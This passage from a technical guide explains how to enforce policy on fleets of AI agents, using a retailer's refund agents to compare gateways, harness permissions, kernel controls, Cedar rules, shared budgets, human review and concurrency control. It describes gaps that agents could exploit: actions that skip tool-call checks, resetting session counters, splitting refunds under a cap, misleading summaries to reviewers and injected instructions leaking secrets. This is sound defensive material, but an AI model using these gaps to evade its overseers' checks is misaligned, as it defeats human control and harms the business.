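To test the analysis, Toyoda and colleagues replayed 15 fixed actions through a real harness called Pi. No model chose the actions, so every run was the same. Seven were tool calls, and the other eight wrote files, started processes, made direct network connections or read credentials.

The researchers compared each control's log of its decisions with a separate sensor's record of kernel events, instead of relying on the log alone. If the log showed that a control had refused an action, they confirmed that the kernel record had no sign of that action taking place.

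| Design | Paths checked, by analysis | Result for the 15 test actions |
|---|---:|---|
| Gateway for HTTP tool servers | 1 | Evaluated only the HTTP tool calls |
| Same gateway, outbound network blocked | 1 | Evaluated only the HTTP tool calls; the block prevented 2 others |
| Same again, with local tool servers behind the gateway | 3 | Evaluated 7; the block prevented 2; missed 6 |
| Harness permissions | 5 | Evaluated 7, missed 8 |
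| Harness permissions and a gateway | 5 | Evaluated 7, missed 8 |
| Policy engine in the agent's process | 5 | Evaluated 7, missed 8 |
| Kernel | 13 | Evaluated 7, missed 8 |

Adding a gateway to harness permissions did not change the count. Both checked tool calls, so the gateway rechecked some of the same actions, while the other eight took effect without being checked.

The kernel control, ActPlane, which Zheng and colleagues built, also evaluated seven actions, but a different seven. It missed eight: all seven tool calls, because none of its hooks covered them, and a network message, because of a documented gap in its hooks. The figure of 13 paths is therefore an upper limit for the kernel position, and an actual product can fall well below it. ActPlane also failed to load on two other Linux kernel versions that the researchers tried.

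Zheng and colleagues had reported much better results for ActPlane. They took 38 rules from real software projects and replayed 190 stretches of coding work, 114 of which broke a rule. ActPlane detected 77% of the violations, while three checks at the tool-call level detected between 34% and 40%. The tool-call checks caught almost nothing when the forbidden effect was hidden behind a harmless-looking program. The two sets of results are compatible because most of the rules in this test concerned commands and files, for which ActPlane has hooks, and Zheng and colleagues promise only that it checks events that reach a configured hook.

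If the retailer had run ActPlane alongside harness permissions and the two hadn't interfered with each other, together they would have evaluated 14 of the 15 test actions. That figure combines results from separate runs, since Toyoda and colleagues didn't test the combination. They conclude that combining designs below the kernel adds information without adding coverage. That is true of the five paths that all those designs miss, but it seems too strong as a general rule, because blocking outbound connections would have stopped two of the eight actions that harness permissions missed.

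The evidence is still thin because the test actions exercised only four of the 15 paths, so most of the larger table rests on analysis alone. A second harness, OpenClaw, gave identical results, but only for the plain gateway. The runs had no model in the loop, so they can't show how often a working agent would take each path. Coverage also doesn't measure whether decisions are right. If someone at the retailer typed the refund limit as $10,000 instead of $100, a $6,000 refund would pass the gateway and still count as checked.

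### The delay a check adds

Delay is rarely a good reason to leave out a rule-based check on tool calls. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report timings for Aegis, which checks each tool call before it runs. Across 1,000 calls, Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. These times include a network round trip and a scan of the call's text.

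The decision itself takes much less time. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) measured an average of 23.7 microseconds for a policy check and its log entry together, and Microsoft (2026) reports that its policy engine makes 99% of decisions in under 0.1 milliseconds. Most of the delay in Aegis therefore probably comes from moving and reading the request.

If a task makes 200 tool calls and each check takes 10 milliseconds, the checks add two seconds. Nian and colleagues put a typical model call at between one and 30 seconds. With one model call before each tool call, the model calls take between 200 and 6,000 seconds in total, so the checks add at most 1%. The retailer's 500 agents together make 2,000 calls a minute, which require 20 seconds of checking and would keep a single checker busy a third of the time.

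If a language model makes each decision in two seconds, 200 checks would take nearly seven minutes. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026), a system for controlling groups of different agents, reduces this delay by applying fixed rules first and sending only unresolved actions to slower stages that assess their meaning. If the rules settled 190 of the 200 checks, the model would add 20 seconds. A ten-minute wait for a manager's approval would take as long as the 10-millisecond checks on 300 tasks with 200 checks each.

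Kernel checks have to be much faster because one tool call can set off thousands of kernel events. If an agent compiles a program and the computer opens 50,000 files, a 10-millisecond check on each file would add more than eight minutes. With 100 rules loaded, ActPlane raised the median time to open a file from 0.58 to 13.4 microseconds, which would add about 0.6 seconds for 50,000 files. Zheng and colleagues measured a total slowdown of 1.9% on replayed agent work and at most 8.4% when compiling Linux.

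### Putting the layers together

The retailer's refund and finance agents need different designs. Refund checks depend on the amount and the order, which a gateway can read. The finance agents run code, so they also need harness permissions to check the tool call and a kernel control to follow what the code does. *AgentBouncer* (2026) tries to combine this information in one system. It pauses each request to the kernel, decides common ones using a preset profile, and passes the rest to a language model along with the task and the tool call that led to them.

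A refusal should also come with a reason. When ActPlane returned the rule an agent had broken and how to comply with it, the agent went on to comply after 97.7% of detected violations, compared with 31.4% when it received a bare error message. Kernel controls normally return only the bare error, so the harness has to add the explanation.

Blocking outbound connections by default is probably the most useful single addition, because most of the changes an agent can make to the outside world require an outbound request, as *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, explains. If the finance agents' machines can connect only to the gateway and the model provider, a script cannot reach the payment company, even though no policy has evaluated the request. Keeping the payment credential in the gateway adds a second barrier, but neither measure protects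 files on the machine itself.

Blocking network access also stops legitimate work. Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, gave a coding agent small tasks in a sandbox without network access. None of their attacks caused harm there, but the agent completed only six of eight harmless runs in one set and 12 of 24 in a larger one, because the others required uploads. Letting a program outside the sandbox send approved requests for the agent made the uploads work again, but it also allowed attacks in which planted instructions made the agent include a secret in a message to an approved service, because the rule checked only the destination.

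Singh and Srinivasa then tried a rule that specified exactly what the agent could publish. It stopped both test attacks but also refused two harmless reports because of their formatting. A more tolerant version accepted the reports and still stopped the attacks, though in only four runs. For the retailer, a rule allowing connections to the payment company is therefore not enough, and some check still has to read the amount and the order.

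An organisation also needs a record of where its checks are supposed to be. Microsoft observes that they tend to be scattered across prompts, application code and policy engines, and it has proposed a standard file, the Agent Control Specification, that lists where and when each policy applies. The organisation still needs to test whether the running system matches the file.

The best test of a control is an action that the system must refuse. Toyoda and colleagues began each run with one and continued only after the control had refused it and the refusal had appeared in the log, because a control that has started may not yet be enforcing anything. For example, if Claude Code's sandbox can't start because a component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox.

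The retailer could ask a refund agent to return $101 on a $150 test order, so that the refund exceeds the $100 limit but not the amount the customer paid. Staff should confirm that the request failed, that the log contains the refusal, and that the payment company has no record of the refund. On a finance agent's machine, they could run a script that tries to connect to a harmless test address outside the approved list. They should repeat these tests after any change to the agents' tools, the harness or the operating system, since any of these changes can create a way to act that no check covers.

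## Writing, testing and applying a policy for all agents

Somebody must write the rule that the enforcement point applies to every refund. Most companies already have rules in handbooks, contracts and the memories of long-serving staff, but software can evaluate very few of them in their current form.

So far the retailer has capped refunds at $100. Suppose it raises the cap before Christmas and adds two sentences to its handbook: "Refund agents may return up to $200 to the card the customer paid with. Nobody may pay a refund onto a gift card."

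### From the handbook to a rule

The handbook leaves several questions open. It doesn't define which programs count as refund agents, whether "up to" includes $200 itself, or whether the limit applies to each refund, each order or each customer. Suppose the payments team decides that a refund agent is any caller whose sign-in token gives its job as "refunds", that $200 is allowed, and that the limit applies to each refund. A first draft in Cedar, Amazon's open-source policy language, might look like this:

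```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Payments___issue_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"retailer-gateway"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("job") &&
  principal.getTag("job") == "refunds" &&
  context.input.amount_cents <= 20000
};

forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Payments___issue_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"retailer-gateway"
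)
when { context.input.method == "gift_card" };
```

The principal is whoever makes the request, and the action is what they want to do. The resource is the target of the action, which in Amazon's agent service is the gateway in front of the tool. The context is any other information the rule can use, here the inputs of the tool call. The amount is in cents because Cedar has no floating-point numbers.

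According to AWS's *Policy Overview*, the gateway turns a tool call into such a request by taking the principal and its job from the signed token, the action from the tool's name, and the context from the call's inputs. The model writes the inputs but not the token, so an instruction planted in a customer's email could change the amount an agent asks for but not the agent's job.

| Request | Permission matches | Prohibition matches | Decision |
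|---|---|---|---|
| Refund agent, $190 to the original card | Yes | No | Allow |
| Stock agent, $60 to the original card | No | No | Refuse |
| Refund agent, $190 to a gift card | Yes | Yes | Refuse |

The stock agent's request fails because Cedar refuses anything that no permission covers, so nobody had to foresee that the agent might try to pay a customer. The drawback is that a new tool doesn't work until somebody writes a permission for it, but its users will notice within minutes. If Cedar allowed requests by default, a forgotten prohibition could go unnoticed for months.

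The third request matches both rules, and in Cedar a prohibition always overrides a permission. The order of the rules therefore doesn't matter, and another team can't accidentally reopen gift-card refunds by adding its own permission. But any exception has to go into the prohibition itself, so if finance later wants to allow gift-card refunds for goods bought with gift cards, adding a permission won't be enough.

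The draft leaves out the retailer's existing limits on the price paid and the age of the order, because the tool call includes neither the price nor the order date. If the team added them as inputs, the model would fill them in and might get them wrong, so the refund tool should look them up in the order record instead.

### Rules drafted from plain English

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy applies Cedar rules to the tool calls that pass through Amazon's agent gateway. AWS previewed it in December 2025 and made it generally available on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). An administrator stores the rules in a policy engine and attaches the engine to one or more gateways, so security staff can change a rule without changing any agent's code.

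Staff can also describe a rule in English and let a language model draft the Cedar. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore adds quality evaluations and policy controls*, the service checks the draft against the tools' names and inputs, then uses automated reasoning to flag rules that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy. Automated reasoning applies mathematical logic to every possible request instead of testing a sample. For example, it could find that a permission for refunds both under $100 and over $200 permits nothing. In a hands-on test, Classmethod's *[Update] Policy feature (preview) has been added to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore #AWSreInvent*, the tester asked in one sentence for orders to be viewable but not changeable. The service returned a permission for reading and a prohibition on creating or updating, which the tester found convenient as a first draft.

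AWS Greenlight went into preview on 1 December 2026. Pogorelec (2026), in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, reports that Greenlight uses a language model to draft rules from a company's procedures, security standards and tool-call logs. It then uses automated reasoning to look for rules that conflict and for routes to resources outside the agent's approved access. Support for multi-agent systems is planned but not yet available.

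These checks can't show whether a rule is the one the company wanted. Frank Dickson, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), says mathematics can prove that a rulebook is consistent, but not that it is right. He adds that the proofs assume tools' reports are true, so they can't detect an identity check that wrongly returns "verified".

Consistency tests would miss several ordinary mistakes. A draft might turn "up to $200" into "less than $200", the comparison in AWS's own sample refund rule, and so refuse a refund of exactly $200. If someone wrote 200 for a tool that takes amounts in cents, the cap would be $2. The draft might cover the refund tool but miss a second tool that issues store credit. CBINEWS also mentions rules written for one spelling of a value, a fault in the first draft above. If an agent sends "giftcard" without the underscore, the prohibition doesn't match,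 the permission does, and the refund goes through.

The best protection is a list of example requests with the right answer beside each, written from the handbook by someone who hasn't seen the draft. For this rule the list might include $200 (allow), $200.01 (refuse) and $190 to "giftcard" (refuse). The draft wrongly allows the third. Adding a condition to the permission that the method must be "original_card" fixes this, because Cedar then refuses every other value, including spellings nobody thought of.

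### Rules that look back

Standard Cedar evaluates each request separately, so it can't catch a repeated refund. In August 2026, AWS released Dogwood, a language whose rules can also depend on what the agent has already done, as InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports. A Dogwood rule could allow a refund only on an order the agent has read in the past hour, or refuse further refunds once those in the past five minutes total $3,000.

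The history covers one session, a series of calls under an ID that the caller chooses. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* warns that a caller can reset a count by starting a new session. The caller can therefore get around a rule that limits a total, but not one that requires an earlier step, because the new session has no record of that step and the rule blocks the call.

AgentGuard, a research system from Fudan University, keeps each session's history on a central server (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026). A small client, about ten lines of code, sends each tool call to the server and waits for a decision. Rules can use the agent's identity, the tool, its inputs, the target address and the session's history. The retailer could use such rules to stop an agent from emailing an outside address after reading customers' personal details, even if the agent may do either alone. Where rules aren't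 enough, the server can refer the decision to a language model or a person. Luo and colleagues don't report how many harmful actions the system stops, and they leave protection for groups of agents to future work.

Microsoft's Agent Control Specification standardises requests to a policy engine and leaves the rules to be written in existing languages such as Rego. It defines eight points at which a harness can request a decision, including before a model call, before a tool call and before the final reply. The engine bases each decision only on the snapshot the harness sends, so if a rule depends on an earlier refund, the snapshot must include that refund. If a programmer leaves it out, the engine decides as though the refund never happened. The design does let a company change its agent framework without rewriting its rules.

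Agents can request the same action in different ways. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) gives the example of three requests to release a payments service: an English sentence, a call to "deploy" with the environment "prod", and a call to "release" with the environment "production". The Faramesh system converts all three to one standard form before it decides. It then computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the standard form, and ties the decision to it. When Fatmi sent a million copies of one request through 64 parallel workers, the action never ran twice.

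Someone still has to tell the software that "prod" and "production" mean the same thing. The test program generated the variations used in the tests, so the results don't show how Faramesh would handle a synonym nobody had listed. The standard form can also make different actions look the same. If a customer bought two $60 kettles and both arrived cracked, two legitimate refunds on one order would look identical unless the form included the item or the complaint number.

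| System | What it decides on | Source of history | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar in AgentCore | One tool call and the caller's token | None | Allow, refuse |
| Dogwood in AgentCore | The same, plus earlier calls | The policy engine, for one session | Allow, refuse |
| AgentGuard | The call, the agent's identity and earlier calls | A central server, for one session | Allow, refuse, review |
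| Agent Control Specification | A snapshot of the agent's situation | The harness | Allow, warn, refuse, escalate |
| Faramesh | The action in standard form | Stored budgets, counters and approvals | Allow, defer, refuse |

### Fixed rules and checks by a model

All five designs can use deterministic rules, which always give the same answer to the same request under the same conditions. An engineer can test such a rule, prove properties of it and explain a decision months later. Some instructions don't fit this form. Finance can put a number on a refund cap, but Shashi Bellamkonda, another analyst quoted by CBINEWS, says that "use good judgement with upset customers" needs a person to interpret it. A language model can attempt that kind of judgement, such as assessing whether a photograph shows a cracked kettle or whether an email contains instructions aimed at the agent.

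The objection is that even a low error rate produces many mistakes when a model repeats a task often enough. *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports a calculation by Matt Garman, the head of AWS, that an error rate of 0.1% over 1,000 loops leaves a success rate of about 35%. The exact figure is nearer 37%. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that any one of them ruins the whole run, which fits a long chain of steps better than a series of separate refunds. The retailer's agents issue 16 refunds a minute, or about 23,000 a day, so a model that misjudged 0.1% of them would make about 23 mistakes a day. Even if every mistake let a bad refund through, the $200 cap would limit the daily loss to about $4,600.

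An attacker who can keep trying is a more serious problem. If a model catches 90% of fraudulent requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one through. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) argues that one non-deterministic component can't be a trustworthy control for another. That is right if "trustworthy" means guaranteed, but a check that stops most of the bad refunds the fixed rules allow is still worth having.

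The two kinds of check work well together if the model supplies evidence and a fixed rule decides. Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* shows this in AgentCore, where a safety model returns a score between 0 and 1 and the policy compares it with a threshold. The Agent Control Specification likewise passes a model's findings to the policy as annotations. One of AWS's sample rules allows a transfer only if the session's total for the day is below a cap, the safety check finds no account number in the text, and the caller isn't in a blocked group. The safety check can therefore refuse a transfer but can't authorise one that fails another condition.

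### One limit for 40 agents

A cap on each refund doesn't limit the total. Suppose a fault in their instructions leads all 40 agents to overpay. If each makes 150 refunds of $190, they pay out $1,140,000, and every payment is within the $200 cap. At their normal combined rate of 16 refunds a minute, this takes six and a quarter hours. They would ordinarily pay out $360,000 in that time.

A Dogwood budget doesn't help if each complaint has its own session, because each session contains a single refund of $190. AgentCore's gateway can also limit requests across all the agents behind it, according to HKU SPACE's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action*, a repost of an AWS announcement. But that wouldn't catch the faulty agents, because they make no more requests than usual. The retailer needs a running dollar total of refunds across all 40 agents, and will probably have to build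 this itself.

The period of an allowance matters as much as the amount. The agents refund about $1.38 million on an ordinary day, so the retailer might set a daily allowance of $1.5 million, and the whole $1.14 million could fit inside it. An hourly allowance of $75,000, compared with usual refunds of $58,000 an hour, would run out after 25 minutes. It would also run out on the busiest days after Christmas, so someone has to adjust it for the season. It makes sense to have both a daily and an hourly allowance.

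A shared allowance fails if the software checks it in one step and spends it in another. Suppose $5,000 of the daily allowance is left and all 40 agents request $190 at the same moment. Each check reads $5,000, finds that $190 is less, and passes. The agents pay out $7,600, which is $2,600 too much, although every check was correct when it ran. (The same kind of conflict affects any data that agents share.)

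The solution is to reserve the money in the same step as the check. In a database this takes one instruction:

```
UPDATE refund_allowance
SET remaining = remaining - 190
WHERE day = '2026-12-05' AND remaining >= 190;
```

The database applies these updates to the row one after another. The first leaves $4,810, the second $4,620, and the 26th $60. The 27th changes nothing because less than $190 remains. The database reports that nothing changed, so the gateway refuses the refund. The system admits 26 refunds totaling $4,940, and the other 14 wait or go to a person. Fatmi's test with a million requests doesn't cover this case of 40 different refunds drawing on the same money, because all of its requests were copies of one action.

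Each reservation needs its own ID and must eventually close. If the payment succeeds, the reservation becomes a recorded expense, and if it fails, the software returns $190 to the allowance. If the payment company doesn't answer, the money should stay reserved until someone finds out what happened, because releasing it might let another agent spend it again. A retry should carry the same ID so that it doesn't reserve another $190.

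Dividing the allowance among the agents in advance would avoid the shared row, but it would leave some of the money unusable. Split equally among 40 agents, the last $5,000 would give each one $125, which is too little for a $190 refund. At 16 refunds a minute, the shared row is not a bottleneck.

### Asking a person

*AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that most businesses keep a person in the loop for critical decisions, and that agents spend much of their time waiting as a result. If the retailer sent every refund to a person and each took a minute to review, it would need 16 people reviewing refunds at all hours. Sending 2% would mean about 460 reviews a day, or nearly eight hours' work for one person.

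That 2% should be cases where a person's judgment can help: refunds over $200, complaints that the rules don't cover, and requests from customers with an unusual number of recent refunds. The reviewer needs the customer's own message as well as the agent's summary, because a manipulated agent may write a convincing but misleading summary. The review request should also show the order, any earlier refunds and the rule that triggered the review. If nobody answers in time, the refund should stay on hold.

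Bellamkonda points out that people who approve every action miss things over time. The retailer can check for this by occasionally adding a test refund that a reviewer should reject. It can also look at ordinary decisions. If a reviewer approves 99% of requests in three seconds each, either the reviewer has stopped reading or the rule is sending the wrong cases for review.

An approval must cover one particular action. Suppose a manager approves a $450 refund, the payment times out and the agent tries again. Asking the manager again would waste time, but treating the approval as general permission would be dangerous. In Faramesh, identical requests wait for the same answer. In one test, a single approval resolved 500 waiting copies, nearly all within nine milliseconds. The permission expires and is tied to the hash of the action, so an agent can't use it for a different amount. Faramesh also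 evaluates the policy again after the approval arrives, so it can refuse if something has changed.

Delegation complicates this because Faramesh's standard form includes the party on whose behalf an action runs. If agents A and B both act for the same employee, a request from either for the same refund could count as the same action, and one approval would cover one payment. If each acts under its own name, B needs a new approval, which is slower but safer if B has wider powers than A.

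Dogwood rules can also check approvals, but whoever writes the rule has to specify what must match. An example in AWS's *Temporal policies* permits a share sale only if an approval in the past hour was for the same stock and the same number of shares. AWS's example of a single-use approval compares neither the account nor the amount, so an agent could get approval for a small transfer and make a large one. It also treats the approval as unused until a transfer has succeeded and the system has recorded the response, so two transfers sent together could presumably both pass, for the same reason that 40 refunds can overspend an allowance. An approval therefore needs to be reserved as well.

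### Releasing a new rule

A new rule can first run in report-only mode, as in Entra. AgentCore calls this mode LOG_ONLY, and Faramesh has an equivalent. Staff should first check how much the setting covers, because if it applies to a whole policy engine, the existing rules aren't enforced during the trial either. Greenlight also lets a team see which recorded calls a proposed change would have blocked.

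The retailer's agents issue about 161,000 refunds a week. If a week's trial shows that a new rule would refuse 0.5% of them, or roughly 800, the payments team could read 100 of those to see whether it agrees. But a trial can't show how agents will react to real refusals. An agent that can't refund $190 might try two refunds of $95. A trial also shows little about a looser rule, because agents whose instructions mention a $100 cap may never have tried to refund more.

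The next stage is therefore to enforce the rule for a few agents, perhaps two of the 40, then ten, then all of them. If the orchestrator assigns complaints at random, the payments team can directly compare the agents under the rule with the rest. A faulty policy can stop agents from working altogether, which is another reason to start small.

Each version of the rule needs a number for the audit record, a named author and its list of example requests. The system also needs a procedure for work in progress when the rule changes. Faramesh rejects any permission issued under an earlier version of the policy. In Fatmi's tests, none of 50,000 attempts to use an outdated permission succeeded. In AgentCore, adding or changing a rule that uses history ends all the engine's active sessions that use history. An agent that continues in an old session gets an error and must start a new session with an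 empty history. Any running totals also restart, so the retailer should avoid such changes during its busiest hours.

### Central and local rules

Departments will want exceptions. Suppose the furniture department needs refunds of up to $500, because a damaged table costs more than a kettle. If the central team has prohibited all refunds over $1,000, the furniture department can write a rule that permits its own agents to refund up to $500. Even if the department makes a mistake in that rule, its agents cannot refund more than $1,000.

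Tightening a rule locally is less intuitive. If the toy department wants a $50 limit and writes a permission for refunds up to $50, nothing changes, because a local permission doesn't replace the central one, which still allows $200. The department has to write a rule that prohibits its own agents from giving refunds over $50. Staff who write local rules should know this, and the example requests for the toy department should include one for $51.

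Leaving all the rules to local teams is also risky. Madatha studied 6,145 configuration files for coding agents in public software projects and found that 10.1% were exact copies of files in unrelated projects. Most had never changed since they were added, and fewer than 1% declared any limits on what the agent could do. The last figure is uncertain because the software used to detect limits was unreliable, and public projects may be less careful than companies. Even so, it is risky to keep a rule such as a refund limit only in files that teams copy and rarely revise.

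### Signs that a rule is too strict or too loose

A rule that is too strict leaves plenty of evidence. Refusals cluster just above the limit, and reviewers approve nearly everything the rule sends them. Some agents split refunds, so the records show refunds of $100 and $90 on the same order a minute apart. Customers write in again about complaints that should have been settled. If the payment company reports more refunds than the gateway handled, some team may have found a way around the rule.

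A rule that is too loose produces few refusals, so the retailer has to look at what the rule allowed. Possible signs include refunds that cluster just below $200, orders refunded for more than their price, a few customers with many refunds, and permissions that no agent has used for months. Staff should also read a random sample of the refunds that passed. With the 6,000 refunds of $190, the refusal log would be empty, and the clearest sign would be the rise in the average refund from $60 to $190.

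## Keeping shared state consistent when agents work at the same time

A refund can satisfy every rule and still be wrong because the order changed after the agent read it. The retailer's agents read and change the same orders, stock counts and prices all day. If an agent acts on an order three tool calls after reading it, 45 seconds have passed and the other agents have made about 1,500 calls.

### Lost updates and stale reads

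Suppose the stock record shows 40 kettles. One agent records a sale of three while another records a delivery of ten. Both read 40, so the first writes 37 and the second writes 50. The record should now show 47, but the second write has erased the sale. Engineers call this a lost update, and neither agent gets an error message.

A stale read can cause damage even when no work is lost. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe an agent that reads a file of shared functions and starts writing code that uses one of them. Meanwhile, a second agent renames that function, so the finished code calls a name that no longer exists. Ordinary programs have the same problem, but they usually act within milliseconds of reading. A model may take seconds or minutes to choose its next step, which gives other agents far more time to change what it read.

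The usual standard for correctness is serializability, which comes from database research. A run is serializable if the agents could have produced the same result by working one after another, in some order. If there are 40 kettles in stock, selling three and receiving ten gives 47 in either order, so a run that ends with 50 is not serializable.

In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured a less obvious failure on a live Kubernetes cluster. A faulty release had left three services running the wrong image, the packaged program that a service starts from. Agent A had to find and repair every affected service. Agent B had to prepare a canary, or trial copy, of one of the three, using whatever image that service was running.

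Agent A listed the services before the copy existed, so its list had three entries. At 4.5 seconds B read the service's image, which was still the faulty one, and at 6.1 seconds it created the copy. At 8.2 seconds A repaired the three services on its list. Both agents reported success, but the copy still had the faulty image. A's final check showed the new copy, but A judged that it was not part of the incident. No alarm went off, because the copy would receive no customer traffic until the next release.

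If A had gone first, B would have copied a repaired image. If B had gone first, A would have found four faulty services and repaired them all. The actual result matches neither order, although each agent followed its instructions.

### Why separate files are not enough

A common precaution is to give each agent its own files or records to change. Lyu and colleagues mention that Claude Code's instructions for teams of agents do this. A and B already worked that way, with A changing only existing services and B changing only the new copy, but the error came from what they read.

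*S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) tested the same arrangement with four agents designing a data pipeline. Each agent owned one component and read all four. Without any checks, 590 of the 639 changes the agents saved relied on an outdated version of another agent's component. When the server refused such changes and made the agent read again, the number fell to zero out of 638.

The test didn't measure whether stale reads made the designs worse. In another of Khan's experiments, four agents each owned part of a coding task, and a language model judged all 600 results coherent, with or without the checks, though nobody had compared the model's judgements with a person's. Stale reads are therefore risky but sometimes harmless. Separate ownership is still worthwhile because it prevents lost updates and adds almost no overhead where the work divides naturally.

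### Waiting, merging, locking and restarting

The simplest remedy is to run one agent at a time. The canary case then takes 50.2 seconds, compared with 31.8 seconds when the agents run together without coordination. A single queue would be far too slow for 500 agents, but the retailer could have a queue for each order, so that only agents working on the same order would take turns. Per-order queues don't protect data that many orders share, such as the stock count.

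Another option is to give each agent a copy of the data and merge the copies afterwards. This suits program code. Yang and colleagues cite a coding system that scored 63.3% when agents had separate copies, 55.5% when they shared one, and 57.2% with a single agent. Merging is the hard part, because comparing files line by line detects two edits to the same line but not the renamed function. A language model can try to merge by meaning, but in Khan's test on 45 pairs of conflicting texts, running the same merge twice gave substantially different wording in two-thirds of cases. Some systems can't be copied at all, such as a payment company's, because two versions of what it has already paid out can't be merged.

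Locks make agents wait only when they need the same thing. In the standard method, two-phase locking, an agent takes a shared lock on everything it reads and an exclusive lock on everything it changes, and keeps them until it finishes. Several agents can hold a shared lock on one item, but an exclusive lock keeps out all other agents. In the canary case, both agents read widely at the start. A then couldn't change the service that B had read, and B couldn't add a copy to the list that A had read. They deadlocked, each waiting for the other. The software detected the deadlock after about 16 seconds and cancelled B, which had to wait for A to finish before starting again. The run took 53.1 seconds, longer than doing the jobs in turn.

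Under the optimistic method, each agent works without locks, and the software checks at the end whether anything the agent read has changed. If so, the agent discards its work and starts again. B had scanned the whole cluster, so all three of A's repairs counted as conflicts, including two unrelated to B's task. B discarded about 32 seconds of work, and the run took 63.7 seconds.

Both methods work well in databases because transactions usually last milliseconds, so waiting for one or repeating it takes little time. An agent may work for minutes or hours, and it tends to read far more files than it needs, each of which is another lock to hold or another reason to restart. The optimistic method also requires the software to keep changes private until the final check, but an agent on a live cluster often has to make a change and see the result before choosing the next step.

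### Telling an agent what has changed

CoAgent, the system that Lyu and colleagues built, relies on the model to work out whether a conflict matters. It works as follows:

1. The software fixes an order for the agents at the start, say A before B. The result must match what they would have produced in that order.
2. The agents run without waiting, and their changes take effect immediately. When an agent reads something, it sees changes by agents earlier in the order but not by later ones.
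3. If A changes something that B has already read, the software sends B a notice with the new value. B's model decides whether the change affects its work and redoes only the steps that depended on the old value.
4. If B changes an item before A does, the software undoes B's change, applies A's and then puts B's back where it still applies. For this purpose, every tool that changes something must come with an inverse, a prepared way to undo it.

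In CoAgent's run of the canary case, A's repair took effect at 15.7 seconds. B received the notice, read the image again, corrected one setting on its copy and kept the rest of its work. B finished 6.4 seconds after A's repair. The whole run took 32.8 seconds, one second more than the uncoordinated run that left the copy faulty.

Notices of changes go only from earlier agents to later ones, because notices in both directions could keep agents correcting their work forever. Suppose two numbers, x and y, both start at 8. Agent A must set x to half of y, and agent B must set y to half of x. If A goes first, x becomes 4 and y becomes 2. If both worked at the same time and each received notice of the other's changes, both would write 4, then correct it to 2, then to 1, and never stop. With A fixed as the earlier agent, A writes 4 and ignores B's changes. B may also have written 4, but after A's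 notice it changes y to 2 and the run ends.

### Ten workloads with two agents

Lyu and colleagues compared the methods on ten workloads, half of them office tasks and half repairs to a live cluster. For each workload, they took an existing task for one agent and designed a conflicting task for a second agent. They ran each method ten times on each workload.

| Method | Time for the canary case | Canary copy | Average speed on ten workloads |
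|---|---:|---|---:|
| One at a time | 50.2 s | Correct | 1.00 |
| No coordination | 31.8 s | Faulty | About 1.5 |
| Locks | 53.1 s | Correct | 1.04 |
| Checking and restarting | 63.7 s | Correct | 0.93 |
| CoAgent | 32.8 s | Correct | 1.4 |

Without coordination, only 13% of trials ended correctly. Locks caused an average of 0.81 deadlocks per trial, which used up nearly all the time saved by working in parallel. Restarting was slower than running the agents in turn and used 1.83 times as many model tokens (the pieces of text that providers charge for). CoAgent used 1.15 times as many tokens as running the agents in turn, and its correctness was within 5% of that method's. In five of its 100 trials, an agent wrongly decided that a notice it had received didn't matter.

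The 13% figure is poor evidence of how often agents conflict in ordinary work, since the researchers designed every pair to conflict. The experiment also used only two agents at a time, both running the same inexpensive DeepSeek model. Two agents form one pair that can conflict, 40 form 780 pairs, and 500 form 124,750. The last of 500 agents in a fixed order could receive notices from the 499 others, and its model would have to read and judge each one. If the model had an independent 5% chance of misjudging each notice, it would have about a 40% chance of making at least one mistake in ten important notices. A stronger model might make fewer mistakes, but nobody has shown that the method works at this scale.

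CoAgent also assumes that tasks end. The retailer's agents run all the time, so each complaint would have to count as a separate task with its own place in the order. The guarantee covers only actions that go through registered tools, each of which declares what it reads and changes. If an agent runs a command outside those tools, the software can't send a notification about it. Lyu and colleagues use another agent to build tools as needed. Over 71 cluster tasks, it built 25 tools, and agents using them completed 63 of the tasks, compared with 45 for agents that could type any command.

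Restarting may use few extra tokens when conflicts are rare. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, varied the number of conflicts among up to 16 agents using GPT-4o-mini. The number of extra tokens rose in proportion to the share of save attempts that failed. When one in ten failed, the agents used about 11% more tokens, and when nearly all failed, they used about twice as many.

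The same paper's summary gives a more encouraging figure for restarting, only 8% extra tokens on one workload, but that comes from a test in which the software made 5% of saves fail at random. In the main comparison, restarting appeared to add no cost, but the system had dropped some conflicting changes. In the editor-and-reviewer workload, it dropped the reviewer's change every time. Locks raised the cost of the most congested workload by 62% with one model and 124% with another. The retailer should therefore count how often its own agents conflict before it adopts anything as elaborate as CoAgent.

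### Checking the condition that matters

For many of the retailer's actions, a small check in the database is enough. Checking the version number on the kettle order prevents a double refund, but it also blocks the refund if somebody has only corrected the delivery address, because any change raises the number.

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured how often a version check blocks actions that are still safe. They defined 16 operations on a PostgreSQL database and changed the data between an agent's read and its write. Some changes made the planned action unsafe, while others were harmless. In 1,600 harmless cases, a version check blocked 80% of the actions. A check of the written conditions that made each action safe blocked none of them. Both checks stopped every unsafe action that those conditions covered.

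For the kettle, such a check might look like this:

```
UPDATE orders
SET refunded = refunded + 60
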